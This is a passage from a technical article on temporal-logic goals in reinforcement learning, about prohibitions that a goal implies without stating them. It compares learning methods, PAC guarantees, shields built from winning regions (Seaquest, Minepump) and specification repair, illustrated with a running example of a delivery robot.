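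The drawback is that the learner no longer gains anything by acting quickly. A robot that waits in the hall for a year before taking the stairs gets the same reward as one that sets off at once. Jackermeier and Abate therefore discount every step in DeepLTL, and acknowledge that the resulting policies may not have the highest possible probability of satisfying the formula. This is a sensible choice for many tasks, but the learner may violate a hidden prohibition to finish sooner.

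### What agents are told to avoid

DeepLTL trains one policy to carry out formulas it has not seen before. For each path through the automaton to an accepting cycle, it extracts a sequence of pairs. Each pair contains the observations the agent should reach, which would move the automaton to the next state on the path, and those it should avoid, which would move the automaton to some other state. If the current automaton state has several sequences, the agent follows the one its learned value function rates highest. During training, the agent earns 1 for completing a random sequence. An observation it should have avoided earns −1 and ends the attempt.

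For "eventually reach the lab", the set of things to avoid is empty because the automaton changes state only when the robot reaches the lab. If the designer writes ¬basement U lab instead, the set contains the basement, and the penalty makes the corridor worth 0.9γ − 0.1γ = 0.8γ. At γ = 0.9 this is 0.72, below the 0.729 for the stairs, so the robot takes the stairs. If the stairs took four steps, they would be worth only 0.656 and the robot would take the corridor again, so a fixed penalty changes the point at which the learner breaks the rule but does not eliminate violations.

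Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) use a hard constraint instead in *One Subgoal at a Time*. Their method, GenZ-LTL, also uses the automaton to determine what to reach and what to avoid, but it treats an observation as one to avoid only if the resulting transition lies on no accepting run. Since such a transition makes the formula impossible to satisfy, they see no reason to let the agent accept it in exchange for more reward.

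The method defines a function h that is positive in states the agent must avoid, and learns the highest value of h that a policy will encounter from each state. A state is feasible if some policy keeps this value at or below zero. In feasible states the agent maximises its reward under a constraint of no violations, and in other states it minimises the violation. If the goal is ¬basement U lab, the hall is feasible because of the stairs, and the constraint rules out the corridor for any discount factor. In practice the method enforces the constraint through learned estimates, so it does not guarantee that the agent will avoid the corridor.

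The feasible set can extend a prohibition to states that the automaton does not rule out. If the top of a slippery ramp inevitably leads to the basement, the formula permits the robot to stand at the top, but that state is infeasible, and the agent can learn to avoid it. Some dead states still count as feasible, however. Under the plain goal "eventually reach the lab", h is never positive, so the basement is feasible. A robot there never reaches the lab, but this does not count as a violation.

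The two methods also differ on goals with several parts. Suppose the goal is F lab ∧ F basement, which requires the robot to visit both the lab and the basement, in either order. From the hall, the robot can reach the basement in one step and the lab in three, but it cannot reach the lab from the basement, so it must visit the lab first. GenZ-LTL compares only the next subgoals. The basement has the higher value because it is closer, so the robot goes there first and can no longer complete the goal.

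DeepLTL compares whole sequences. If its value function is accurate, "basement, then lab" has a value of zero and the robot goes to the lab first. The lab-first sequence also includes avoiding the basement at the start, because entering it would take the automaton off the chosen path. DeepLTL drops such a restriction if leaving the path would reduce expected reward only slightly. Here the robot would lose all of the expected reward, so the restriction stays, and the learned values supply the rule about order that the formula lacks.

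Guo and colleagues acknowledge that solving one subgoal at a time can miss a solution. The agent switches to another subgoal when it exceeds a time limit, which is based on the longest time any subgoal took at the end of training. If no subgoals are left, the method reports failure, but this does not prove that the formula was impossible to satisfy. They add that nobody can determine in advance whether a formula can be satisfied without knowing the MDP. Time limits and learned values are both imperfect evidence of a dead state. With γ = 0.9, a state 100 steps from the lab has a value of about 0.00003, which a learner can hardly distinguish from the basement's value of zero.

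In their own experiments, Jackermeier and Abate trained each method for 15 million steps and tested it on 16 complex formulas in three simulated environments. DeepLTL's success rates ranged from 86% to 100%, while those of GCRL-LTL, an earlier method that also works from Büchi automata, ranged from 0% to 100%.

Guo and colleagues compared GenZ-LTL with both and with two other methods, in a grid of letters and in a continuous space of coloured regions. On the most complex formulas in the continuous space, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 98% of runs on average and DeepLTL in 87%. The difference was larger for goals that never end, such as visiting several regions forever while always avoiding another. On these goals, GenZ-LTL entered the forbidden region in 3% to 7% of runs, depending on the formula, and DeepLTL in 13% to 39%.

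These results support using hard constraints to enforce prohibitions that the formula states explicitly, but they provide less evidence about the robot's basement. The violation rates for endless goals count only entries into regions that the formula names, all the formulas in the main comparison were satisfiable, and neither environment has one-way moves in Guo and colleagues' description.

### One formula for the hazard and the goal

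A common way to write a task is "always avoid the hazard, and eventually reach the goal". Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, study this combination on a grid with bombs and goal cells. They observe that G ¬bomb ∧ F goal can be rewritten as

¬bomb U goal

under three assumptions: the goal is a terminal state, it is not itself a bomb, and the run stops when the agent reaches it.

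The last assumption matters most for the robot. If the run continues after the delivery, G ¬basement ∧ F lab still forbids the robot from entering the basement, but ¬basement U lab allows it. Starting from the first formula in such a building is the same mistake as deleting the move to the basement from the map.

The formulas apply to finite runs, so "eventually" means "before the run ends". An agent that avoids every bomb but has not reached its goal by then has failed.

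Ansarifard and colleagues train two kinds of sequence model using only a fixed set of recorded runs. Their training objective combines the usual prediction error with a logic term that penalises a low estimated probability of satisfying the formula. A weight α between 0 and 1 sets the importance of the logic term.

The behaviour of the Decision Transformer, which generates actions given a desired reward, changed abruptly as α increased. Up to α = 0.4, it hit a bomb in every run. At 0.6, it hit no bombs but never reached the goal, so it satisfied the safety part of the formula but not the liveness part. At 0.8, it reached the goal safely in every run.

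The Trajectory Transformer, which models states and rewards as well as actions, improved much less. On the combined formula, its best setting raised the share of successful runs from 1.8% to 4.7%, but it also hit slightly more bombs than before. The experiments use one small environment and average results over three training runs, so they do not show how well the method works elsewhere. Bombs are also the easy case for such a method, because they appear explicitly in the formula.

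### Learning without resets

In most of these experiments, someone returns the agent to a starting position after each attempt, but a robot working in a real building may have to learn without such resets. Kazemi and colleagues restrict this kind of learning to absolutely live goals, which no finite history can violate. Whatever the agent did while learning is then a harmless prefix.

A finite history can still make the goal unreachable. Kazemi and colleagues therefore also assume that the MDP is communicating, meaning that any state can be reached from any other under some policy, which excludes traps such as the basement. In a communicating MDP, the highest achievable probability of meeting an absolutely live goal is either 0 or 1. They extend their results to weakly communicating MDPs, in which some states need not be reachable from each other.

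Even if the building satisfies this assumption, its product with an automaton may not. For "eventually reach the lab", the automaton moves from "not yet" to "visited" and never returns, so once the agent has visited the lab, it can't get back to any product state marked "not yet". Kazemi and colleagues therefore construct a reward machine, which is an automaton that issues rewards. Its product with a communicating environment is also communicating.

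They also replace discounting with the average reward per step. With a reward of 1 per delivery, the robot that uses the stairs averages 0.25, since each round trip takes four steps. The robot that uses the corridor eventually falls and averages 0 in the long run. The stairs therefore correctly rank higher, without the need to choose a discount factor. If the basement had a one-step exit to the hall, the building would be communicating and the corridor would average 0.45. Ranking the corridor higher would then be correct, because both routes would satisfy the goal with probability 1 and the corridor would deliver more often.

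Replacing any satisfiable goal φ with Fφ, which requires the agent to satisfy φ from some point on, makes the goal absolutely live. But this weakens a safety goal. "Never enter the basement" becomes "eventually stop entering the basement", which allows any finite number of visits. A designer who cannot accept even one visit needs a different method, such as a component that blocks dangerous actions at run time.

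### Which goals come with a guarantee

If an agent has to discover its prohibitions by experience, the designer needs to know how much experience is enough. The standard guarantee is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. For any tolerance ε and failure probability δ, the learner must find a policy within ε of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples must be at most polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

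In 2021, Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL goal has this guarantee in all environments exactly when it is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of initial steps always determines whether a run satisfies it. For example, "reach the lab within ten steps" is finitary, but "eventually reach the lab" and "never enter the basement" are not.

The counterexample uses two environments that differ only in which of two actions is the good one. In the robot example, the actions are trying each of two unmarked doors in the hall. One leads to the lab and the other to the basement, and the robot does not know which is which. The doors are usually locked, and each attempt to open one succeeds with probability p. A robot that keeps trying the right door reaches the lab with probability 1, and one that keeps trying the wrong door never does.

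Until a door has opened, the robot has learned nothing that distinguishes them and can only guess. After N attempts, the probability that neither has opened is (1 − p)ᴺ, and a wrong guess then has a probability of at least one half in one of the two environments. To keep the failure probability below δ, the robot needs

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

attempts. With δ = 0.1, this is 161 attempts for p = 0.01 and 1,609 for p = 0.001. As p approaches 0 the number grows without limit, although the numbers of states and actions stay the same. Since the robot does not know p, no number of attempts fixed in advance is enough. A simulator that lets the learner sample any action in any state does not help, because the proof covers that case too.

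Yang and colleagues also ran existing algorithms on an environment of this kind, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell.

This theorem still stands, but later work has shown what extra information is enough for learning. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, present an algorithm that needs only polynomially many samples for any LTL goal if it is given the "ε-recurrence time". Under any fixed policy, the agent eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. The ε-recurrence time is the number of steps within which, with probability at least 1 − ε, the agent has visited every state in such a set twice.

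A designer who instead knows the smallest positive transition probability can use a bound on the recurrence time that Perez and colleagues derive from it, but the bound can be very loose. In the building with the corridor and the stairs, which has six places counting each of the two landings as one, the bound for ε = 0.1 is about 36 million steps, while the actual recurrence time is about 45.

Palasamudram and colleagues do not need such knowledge, but their guarantee is weaker. Their algorithm works in stages. It guesses that the smallest transition probability is 1/2, then halves the guess, the tolerance and the permitted failure probability at each stage. Once the guess is low enough, each stage finds a near-optimal policy with high probability. Once the tolerance is smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best, any near-optimal policy must be optimal. The failure probabilities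 have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and from some stage on the algorithm produces only optimal policies.

For "eventually reach the lab" with the corridor and the stairs, the smallest probability and the gap are both 0.1, so the two conditions hold from the fourth stage. But the robot cannot detect that it has reached this stage, since there might be a transition of probability 0.001 that it has not yet encountered. Under the guarantee, the designer knows that the learner will eventually respect the prohibition, but not when to stop training.

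Other results cover particular classes of problem. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) gives nearly optimal sample bounds for "infinitely often" goals with one constraint, if the learner has a simulator, and leaves more general temporal goals to future work. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) uses a quantity called expected conditional distance to study games in which a second player also moves.

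### What the learner has to experience

To discover that it must not take the corridor before its first delivery, the robot has to learn two unstated facts: the corridor sometimes leads to the basement, and the basement has no way out.

For the first, it or some other robot has to fall. A 95% chance of at least one fall takes 29 trips if the probability of falling is 0.1 per trip, and 2,995 trips if it is 0.001. For a single delivery, a risk of 0.001 hardly matters, since the corridor is then within 0.001 of the best policy. But if the robot has to visit the lab infinitely often, any positive risk makes an eventual fall certain, so a small risk matters as much as a large one. Palasamudram and colleagues note that the set of states from which an agent can satisfy a goal with probability 1 depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. A single transition that the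 learner has never seen can therefore change its best policy completely.

Optimistic algorithms steer the agent towards this experience. The algorithm of Perez and colleagues treats any action it has not yet tried often enough as if it guaranteed success. It will keep sending the robot down the corridor until it has enough samples, and about one trip in ten will end in the basement. This is an efficient way to learn in a simulator, but in a real building someone has to carry the robot back upstairs after each of those failed trips.

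Learning that the basement has no exit is harder, because the robot can only observe that it has not found one. If it knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01, then after about 300 failed attempts with an action it can conclude with 95% confidence that the action never leads out. Without such a lower limit, no number of attempts is enough, since an exit might open once in a million tries. A deadline avoids the problem, because a robot that must reach the lab within ten steps has failed if it is still in the basement at the tenth step, whether or not there is an exit.

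## Shields that keep a goal attainable

If the designer already knows that the corridor can drop the robot into the basement and that the basement has no exit, the robot doesn't have to learn this by falling. A program can work out the hidden prohibition before training begins, and a shield can enforce it from the first step. A shield is a component that checks each action an agent proposes and replaces any that would violate a formal specification.

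Most shields enforce stated safety rules. For the robot on the original map, such a shield stores the list of permitted moves and refuses all others. A designer can instead build the shield from the winning region, the states from which the robot can guarantee its whole specification, including "eventually reach the lab". This shield also blocks moves that the safety rules permit but that would take the robot out of the region.

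| Robot's behaviour | Shield for the listed moves | Shield from the winning region |
|---|---|---|
| goes straight from the dock to the lab | blocks it | blocks it |
| goes to the basement before visiting the lab | allows it | blocks it |
| goes to the basement after visiting the lab | allows it | allows it |
| waits in the hall forever | allows it | allows it |

In the building with the corridor and the stairs, the program that computes the winning region treats the outcome of a corridor trip as a move by the environment. The environment could send the robot to the basement, so the shield blocks the corridor until the robot has been to the lab. It does this for any discount factor and before any robot has fallen. But if the stairs were closed, no strategy could guarantee a delivery. The hall would be outside the winning region, and the method would produce no shield, even though a corridor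 trip succeeds nine times in ten.

### Building the shield

*Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) builds shields of this kind from GR(1) specifications, which require the system to reach its goals infinitely often if the environment satisfies the assumptions made about it. The robot's goal can be written in this form as G F *seen*, where *seen* becomes true at the first visit to the lab and stays true.

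A synthesis tool called Spectra computes the winning region W. At run time, one labelling function translates what the agent observes into the specification's environment variables, and another translates each available action into its system variables. Together they give the next state that each action would produce. Let ρᵉ and ρˢ be the rules for single steps of the environment and the system, and let W′ mean that the next state is in the winning region. The shield permits an action if the step satisfies

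(W ∧ ρᵉ) → (ρˢ ∧ W′).

The paper omits W′ from this formula, but its propositions require it. Without W′, the robot's early move from the hall to the basement would pass the test, because the hall is in the winning region and the move is on the list.

If the agent proposes a forbidden action, the shield substitutes a permitted one, chosen either at random or by a ranking such as the agent's own value estimates. Georgescu and colleagues keep the shield in place both during and after training, so that the agent does not learn to rely on actions it will not be able to take.

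By Proposition 1, if the environment starts correctly and follows its step rules, every state of the run is in W. The proof is by induction. The first state is in W by construction. The system has a winning strategy from any state in W, so whatever the environment does next, some permitted action leads to another state in W, and the shield allows only such actions.

Proposition 2 has two parts:

- Correctness: in every reachable state the shield permits at least one action, so the agent never gets stuck, and the run satisfies the system's safety rules.
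- Minimum deviation: the shield overrides the agent only when its action would leave the winning region.

The goal therefore remains attainable from every state the agent visits, but Georgescu and colleagues state that the shield does not enforce the goal itself. A robot that waits in the hall forever never leaves the winning region, so the shield does not intervene. The shield enforces only the restrictions that the goal places on finite behaviour. The reward function has to make the robot set off, for example by giving a discounted reward for each delivery.

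The goal is also attainable only in the specification's sense, where a run counts as a win if the environment breaks its assumptions. With the badly worded assumption "the lift comes infinitely often", the basement is in the winning region, so the shield would let the robot go down there.

### A rule that nobody wrote

One of the paper's two case studies is Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers, shoots at enemies and must surface for air. The specification represents oxygen as a number from 0 to 64 and depth as a multiple of 4, from 0 at the surface to 92. Each move up or down changes the depth by 4, and each moment under water uses one unit of oxygen. Divers appear at depths 24, 44, 68 and 92, and the submarine must rescue them from all four depths infinitely often.

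In the body of the paper, Georgescu and colleagues list "never run out of oxygen" among the guarantees. The full specification in the appendix does not contain this rule, and they explain there that it is unnecessary. The specification says instead that a submarine without oxygen can move neither up nor down. The prohibition then follows from the rescue goals:

1. A submarine that runs out of oxygen under water cannot move, and no assumption obliges the environment to give it more oxygen there.
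2. It may therefore stay at one depth forever. Divers at other depths remain where they are until the submarine comes, so at least three of the four rescue goals fail.
3. The state is therefore outside the winning region, and so is every state from which the submarine can't avoid it.

The third step makes the rule stricter than "never run out". Surfacing from depth 92 takes 23 moves, so a submarine there with 22 units of oxygen cannot reach the surface in time. The shield has to keep at least one unit for each move needed to surface, although the specification contains no such rule. An empty tank does no harm at the surface, where it refills, and the game starts in that state.

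An agent trained without a shield shows how much the two rules differ. During training it had oxygen left 98% of the time but was in the winning region only 74% of the time. So for about a quarter of the time it was on course to run out, and a monitor that checked only the gauge would have missed nearly all of this because the agent usually still had oxygen.

If a rule is left unwritten because the goals imply it, removing those goals also removes the rule. If the designer kept only the rescue goal for depth 24, a submarine that ran out of oxygen at exactly that depth would satisfy the specification, because the environment would have to keep sending divers there and each would count as rescued. That state would be in the winning region, so the shield would let the submarine enter it. A designer who wants to protect the submarine for its own sake should therefore write the oxygen rule explicitly,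 even while the goals still imply it.

### When an assumption fails

The winning region is correct only if the environment behaves as the specification assumes. Georgescu and colleagues' second case study, Minepump, shows what happens when it doesn't. A controller runs a pump that keeps a mine from flooding, under two rules:

- After high water, the pump must be on in the next step.
- After methane, the pump must be off in the next step, because it could cause an explosion.

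The specification assumes that two consecutive steps of pumping clear the high water, and that high water and methane never occur together. If they do occur together, the pump must be both on and off in the next step, so no action is correct.

An environment checker watches for violations of the assumptions. When it finds one, the system pauses the agent and repairs the specification by inductive logic programming, a technique that searches for logical rules consistent with given examples. The repair has up to four steps:

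1. The learning program takes the recorded run as an example that the assumptions must allow, and weakens them until they do. In Minepump it can simply delete the assumption that methane and high water never coincide.
2. Spectra checks whether the system can still meet all its guarantees. If it can, Spectra computes a new winning region and the repair is finished.
3. If it cannot, Spectra produces a counter-strategy, which is a way for the environment to force a violation. The learning program uses it to weaken the guarantees, and repeats this with further counter-strategies if necessary.
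4. Spectra computes the winning region of the weakened specification, and the new shield takes over.

According to the paper's Theorem 3, the new shield enforces the repaired specification on every run that meets the repaired assumptions. The theorem does not show that the repaired specification is still useful. The procedure tries small changes first, but if nothing stronger is realizable, it can end with a guarantee that is always true.

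For Minepump, the repaired rule requires pumping after high water only if there is no methane. Weakening the methane rule would also have removed the contradiction, but Georgescu and colleagues kept that rule because they judged pumping in methane to be highly dangerous. That judgement depends on knowledge of mines and cannot be derived from the logic alone.

They trained agents for 200,000 steps in a simulation where the original assumption held, then tested them in one where methane and high water could occur together. The reward deducts the cost of electricity, the cost of switching the pump, and a penalty for high water. The electricity price varies by a factor of four. The success rate is the share of episodes that satisfy the repaired rules. The table gives averages over 10 random seeds.

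| Controller in the changed mine | Success | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| agent with the adaptive shield | 1.00 | about −765 |
| agent with a fixed shield for both original rules | 0.00 | about −747 |
| fixed controller with the repaired rules, no learning | 1.00 | about −1018 |

When the original rules conflict, the fixed shield lets the agent's action through. The agent then pumps despite the methane, earning slightly more reward but breaking the methane rule in every episode. The fixed controller obeys the repaired rules but follows a single strategy, whereas the learning agent can pump early while electricity is cheap. With the adaptive shield, the agent earns about 18 points less reward than the unsafe agent and about 250 more than the fixed controller.

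### The methane-free window

The two pump rules are safety rules. Georgescu and colleagues also consider a version with the liveness goal that high water always eventually clears. This version is unrealizable under the original assumptions, because methane may be present forever and the pump must stay off while it is. As with the lift that may refuse every call, a correct continuation always exists, but the system cannot bring it about alone.

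They therefore add the assumption

G F (¬methane ∧ X ¬methane),

where X means "in the next step". Infinitely often, there must be two consecutive steps without methane. The methane rule acts with a delay of one step, so such a window leaves the pump free to run for two steps in a row, which is exactly what the specification says it takes to clear the water.

In their simulation, this assumption holds with probability 1, because a methane episode ends at each step with probability 1/4 and the next step is then also free of methane with probability 5/6. In a real mine, no finite observation can confirm or refute the assumption, so the environment checker can only warn that no window has occurred for a long time. Georgescu and colleagues do not let such a warning trigger a repair.

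The success rates in both case studies measure only whether the agents followed the safety rules. They are not evidence about liveness, because they don't show how often the agents cleared the water or rescued divers from every depth.

### How the prohibition changed in Seaquest

For the Seaquest test, the experimenters changed the game so that once oxygen fell to 48, it ran down at two units per step instead of one. This changes the hidden prohibition, because the submarine now needs nearly two units of oxygen for each step of depth on its way up.

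According to the repair record, at oxygen 48 and depth 35 the procedure first deleted the assumption that the faster rate never begins at that level. The specification was then unrealizable, so the procedure also deleted the rescue goals for the two deepest positions. The likely reason is that the tank holds only 64 units, and at two units per move, a round trip to depth 68 takes 34 moves and about 68 units. A round trip to depth 44 takes about 44 units.

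Two goals remained at different depths after the repair, so the unwritten oxygen rule still held. A submarine stranded at either depth would fail the goal at the other. If only one goal had remained, the rule would have had the gap described earlier.

Georgescu and colleagues trained each agent for up to 10 million steps and averaged over 5 seeds. Success means never running out of oxygen. All three shielded agents below had a success rate of 1.00 in training, where oxygen loss was normal.

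| Shield | Training reward | Reward after the change | Success after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| original, never repaired | 224.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| repaired before training | 261.8 | 75.6 | 1.00 |
| adaptive, repaired when the rate changed | 224.6 | 58.8 | 1.00 |

The agent with the original shield never ran out of oxygen in training but did so in every test episode, where its shield still enforced the rule for the old rate. The agent whose shield was correct from the start of training earned more than the adaptive one, perhaps because it had learned under the restrictions that applied in the test.

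Two learning methods that limit violations through training, without a shield, also stayed in the winning region throughout the Seaquest test, so that test does not show that a shield is necessary. In the Minepump test, they were outside the region 6% to 7% of the time.

The adaptive shield also benefited from favourable conditions. The specification already contained a variable for faster oxygen loss and rules under which the faster loss never began, so the repair only had to delete one of those rules. The change also came early in a dive. A submarine that leaves the surface with a full tank can be no deeper than 64 when its oxygen reaches 48, and at the new rate it needs about 32 units to return from there. If the rate had doubled at 25 units, the original shield would have allowed the submarine to be at depth 92 then, and no repair could have brought it up in time.

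Finally, the specification leaves out the enemies, so the shield's guarantee covers oxygen, depth and divers but does not rule out a shark hitting the submarine before it reaches its goal.

### Making the agent pursue the goal

A different kind of shield also makes the agent pursue its goal. Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, apply it to agents that have already finished training and choose their actions at random, with learned probabilities. Their method works for any goal that a Büchi automaton can express. It uses a strategy template, which lists three kinds of restriction on actions in particular states:

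- Unsafe actions, which the agent must never take.
- Co-live actions, which it may take only finitely often.
- Live groups. If the agent is infinitely often in a state where a group offers an action, it must take actions from that group infinitely often.

Every policy that follows the template meets the goal. For "visit the lab infinitely often" on the original map, going from the hall to the basement is unsafe, and going from the hall to the lab forms a live group. For "from some point on, stay in the hall", going to the lab would be co-live.

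The shield gives unsafe actions probability 0 and makes co-live actions less likely each time the agent takes them. For a live group, it counts how often the agent has passed up the group's actions since last taking one. It multiplies this count by γ (unrelated to the discount factor), adds the result to the probability of those actions, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. It also removes any action whose probability is at or below a threshold θ.

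Suppose the trained robot in the hall waits with probability 0.8 and goes to the lab or the basement with probability 0.1 each, with γ = 0.1 and θ = 0.05. The shield removes the option of going to the basement, which raises the lab's probability to 0.11. After 10 waits, the lab's probability is 0.58. After 151 waits, the probability of waiting has fallen to the threshold θ, so the shield removes the option of waiting and the robot must go to the lab. With γ = 1, the shield removes that option after 16 waits. A user can change γ while the robot works, for instance to make it visit a charging station promptly when its battery is low.

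Anand and colleagues prove that every run that starts in the winning region then satisfies the goal, either with certainty or with probability 1. For certainty, the designer treats random outcomes as an opponent's choices; for probability 1, the designer treats them as random. A robot that depends on the lift, with its probability of 0.9 per call, can meet only the weaker standard, probability 1. To compute the template, the designer needs to know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are.

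A further theorem is meant to limit how much the shield interferes. For histories of any fixed length, small enough values of γ and θ should leave each history almost as probable as it was without the shield, provided that it begins some run that satisfies the goal. The proof relies on the claim that such a history contains no unsafe action. This is true if every action has only one possible outcome, but the corridor is a counterexample. A robot can take the corridor, arrive safely, and satisfy the goal by using the stairs from then on, but the shield gives that history probability 0 because it blocks the corridor.

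On 383 randomly generated grids, the shield made a robot visit its target region much more often than adding randomness to its actions did, with a similar average reward. The conference version of *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) also tested the shield on a simulated lunar lander that had learned to land safely but not necessarily on the landing pad. The lander has eight continuous state variables, but the shield used a two-dimensional grid on which every thruster command moves the lander by one cell. The proof does not apply to such a crude model, but with a suitable γ the lander landed on the pad in 87% of 200 trials.

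New goals can arrive while the robot is running, and the shield combines their templates with the existing one if the robot is still in the joint winning region. Anand and colleagues observe that most robots can retrace their steps, so for them a new goal of visiting some place never makes this region smaller. A one-way passage, such as stairs down to a basement, breaks this assumption. A robot that has legitimately gone down the stairs after its delivery cannot accept a second delivery.

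### Shields for stated rules and unknown probabilities

Researchers can now build safety-only shields without knowing the exact transition probabilities. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues estimate a range for each probability from samples. Their shield keeps the probability that the agent breaks a stated safety rule at or below a chosen limit p, even if every true transition probability has the worst value in its range.

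The shield does this by tracking a budget. Suppose the rule is "never enter the basement", p is 0.15, and the corridor is known to drop the robot into the basement with probability 0.1. The shield permits a first trip. If the robot arrives safely, its remaining budget is 0.05/0.9, or about 0.056, which is too little to take the corridor again with certainty. From then on, it may use the corridor only as one option in a random choice.

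The hidden rule ¬basement W lab is a safety property, so a designer who has derived it can give it to a robust shield. When the stairs are closed, that shield would let the robot try the corridor, whereas the winning-region method produces no shield. But the robust shield enforces only the rules it is given. If the building also has a waiting bay that the robot may never be able to leave, and no rule covers the bay, the shield will let the robot enter it.

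With few samples, the shield has to be conservative. If the robot fell on 10 of 100 trial trips, a 95% confidence interval for the probability of falling runs from about 0.05 to 0.18, so a shield with a limit of 0.15 cannot permit the trip. With 1,000 falls in 10,000 trips, the upper end is about 0.106, so the shield can permit it.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues sampled each action in each state between 10 and 20,000 times in three simulated environments. Their shields stayed within the required limit, whereas shields based on point estimates often exceeded it when there were few samples. In a version of Pacman with slippery movement, the smallest samples left the ranges so wide that no shield could meet the limit.

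More samples alone cannot rule out an unseen transition, as in the search for an exit from the basement. The designer must therefore either know which transitions are possible or assume a minimum probability for each.

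## Repairing the specification or keeping it

A shield can keep the robot out of the basement without changing the specification, but the next person who reads the list of moves will again conclude that the robot may go down there at any time. When a specification is not machine-closed, its author can write the prohibition into the safety part, weaken the goal so that it excuses the blocked cases, add a way out of the dead states, replace the goal with fairness conditions, or keep the specification as it is.

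### Four repairs for the robot

The table compares the correct behaviours after each change with those in S ∧ L, using the robot's original map and the goal "eventually reach the lab". All four changes produce a machine-closed pair.

| Change | Correct behaviours added | Correct behaviours removed |
|---|---|---|
| add the rule ¬basement W lab to the map | none | none |
| weaken the goal to F (lab ∨ basement) | routes that end in the basement without a delivery | none |
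| add a move from the basement to the hall | routes that use the new move and visit the lab at some point | none |
| replace the goal with WF(¬seen ∧ Next) | routes that end in the basement without a delivery | none |

Writing the prohibition into the safety part is the only repair that leaves the set of correct behaviours unchanged. It is always available, but someone has to keep the rule up to date. If the building later gets a lift up from the basement, ¬basement W lab will still forbid early descents that have become harmless, whereas the original S ∧ L would allow them once someone added the lift to the map. This repair also works only if the forbidden step is the robot's own.

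Weakening the goal to F (lab ∨ basement) lets a robot satisfy its specification by driving straight to the basement. This is reasonable if the basement is an acceptable outcome, for instance because the repair workshop is there. The designer might prefer a narrower exception that covers only robots that had a fault when they entered the basement. But then the prohibition still applies to all other robots, so the pair is still not machine closed.

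Adding a move from the basement to the hall leaves no dead states, so a robot that goes down too early can come back and deliver. The One-Bit algorithm repairs the deadlock in the flag algorithm in a similar way, by letting process 1 lower its flag and try again. The new move must also be possible in the real building. If nobody installs a lift, the specification will pass the test, but the robot will still get stuck in the basement.

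On this map, the fairness condition WF(¬seen ∧ Next) allows exactly the same behaviours as the weakened goal, F (lab ∨ basement). A designer who writes the weakened goal has accepted the basement as an outcome, while one who writes the fairness condition still has to check whether the robot eventually reaches the lab and, when the check fails, add the rule or the lift.

### The case for leaving it alone

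In 1990, Dederichs and Weber advised against such specifications and objected to Alpern and Schneider's definition of liveness. They called it an anomaly that, under this definition, a liveness property can implicitly rule out finite behaviours when it should constrain only infinite behaviour. They wanted every specification to consist of a safety property and a property that is live relative to it. Under their own definition, "eventually reach the lab" would not count as a liveness property for the original map, so a reader who saw the word "liveness" could rely on the map to show every forbidden step.

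Abadi and colleagues agreed that most reasonable specifications will have this form, but replied that avoiding all others is "neither desirable nor possible". They also rejected the new definition, arguing that the difficulty comes from liveness itself and that changing the definition cannot remove it. Dederichs and Weber published a one-page answer to this reply in the same issue of the journal.

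It matters little who was right about the definition. Renaming "eventually reach the lab" does not change the fact that the robot cannot leave the basement, and researchers now use both the ordinary and the relative notion. The advice to avoid specifications that are not machine-closed does have practical consequences, and the reply gives two reasons against it. Some requirements are simpler to state without machine closure, and proofs produce specifications without it even when the author started from machine-closed ones.

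### Serializability and sequential consistency

The reply gives Lamport's 1989 general specification of serializability as its example of a simple specification that is not machine closed. A database that runs many transactions at once is serializable if the results are the same as if it had run them one at a time, in some order. Sequential consistency is a similar requirement for shared memory. All reads and writes must fit a single order that keeps each process's own operations in sequence, and in which every read returns the value most recently written.

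A small example shows why a specification of this kind can fail the test. Suppose a shared record starts at 0. The robot writes 1 to it once, after its delivery, and a client's program reads it once. The specification keeps a hidden list, which represents the order that has to exist:

- Safety: the read may return 0 or 1. Any finished operation may join the end of the list, but a read that returned 0 may join only before the write, and a read that returned 1 only after it.
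- Liveness: every finished operation eventually joins the list.

If the robot writes 1 and the client then reads 0, the behaviour can still be correct, because the read can go on the list before the write. This is deliberate, since a client that reads from a cache may get an old value. But if the write goes on the list first, the read can never go on it, and the liveness part fails. The liveness part therefore forbids a step that the safety part allows.

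The safety part also allows the client to read 1 before the robot has written anything. The liveness part then requires the robot to write 1 later. A participant in Leslie Lamport's mailing-list discussion of machine closure noticed that sequential consistency, oddly, lets a read return the result of a write that has not yet occurred. No one can build a memory that answers reads this way unless it controls what the robot will do.

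To make the example machine closed, the author would have to add rules about when the write may join the list and which answers remain possible afterwards. This is manageable with one read and one write, but with many clients and values the rules would have to state that some suitable order is still attainable after every step, which is harder to understand than the original requirement that an order exists. The author could instead describe a memory with a single copy of the record, where each read returns the current value. This is machine closed, but it excludes the client that reads an old value from its cache, so it specifies one possible design rather than the requirement.

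### How a proof can destroy machine closure

The claim that avoidance is impossible depends on how people prove that a detailed specification implements a more abstract one. The usual method maps each state of the detailed system to a corresponding state of the abstract one, then checks the mapping step by step. Sometimes the detailed state does not contain enough information to do this. In Abadi and Lamport's example, a system displays ten arbitrary values in turn. The abstract specification chooses all ten before displaying any, while the detailed one chooses each value as it displays it. An observer sees the same behaviours from both, but halfway through, the detailed state does not contain the values still to come.

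The remedy is a prophecy variable, an extra variable whose value predicts a future choice. The program may later make only the predicted choice. If the variable can take a value for every possible choice, adding it does not change what an observer can see.

*Auxiliary Variables in TLA+* (2017) shows how a variable that predicts future values can destroy machine closure. Suppose a system sends a sequence of integers, and a variable p predicts the next one but can also take the non-integer value ∞. When p is ∞, no send can match the prediction, so the system halts. This is harmless if the specification has only a safety part, because the original system could also halt at any point.

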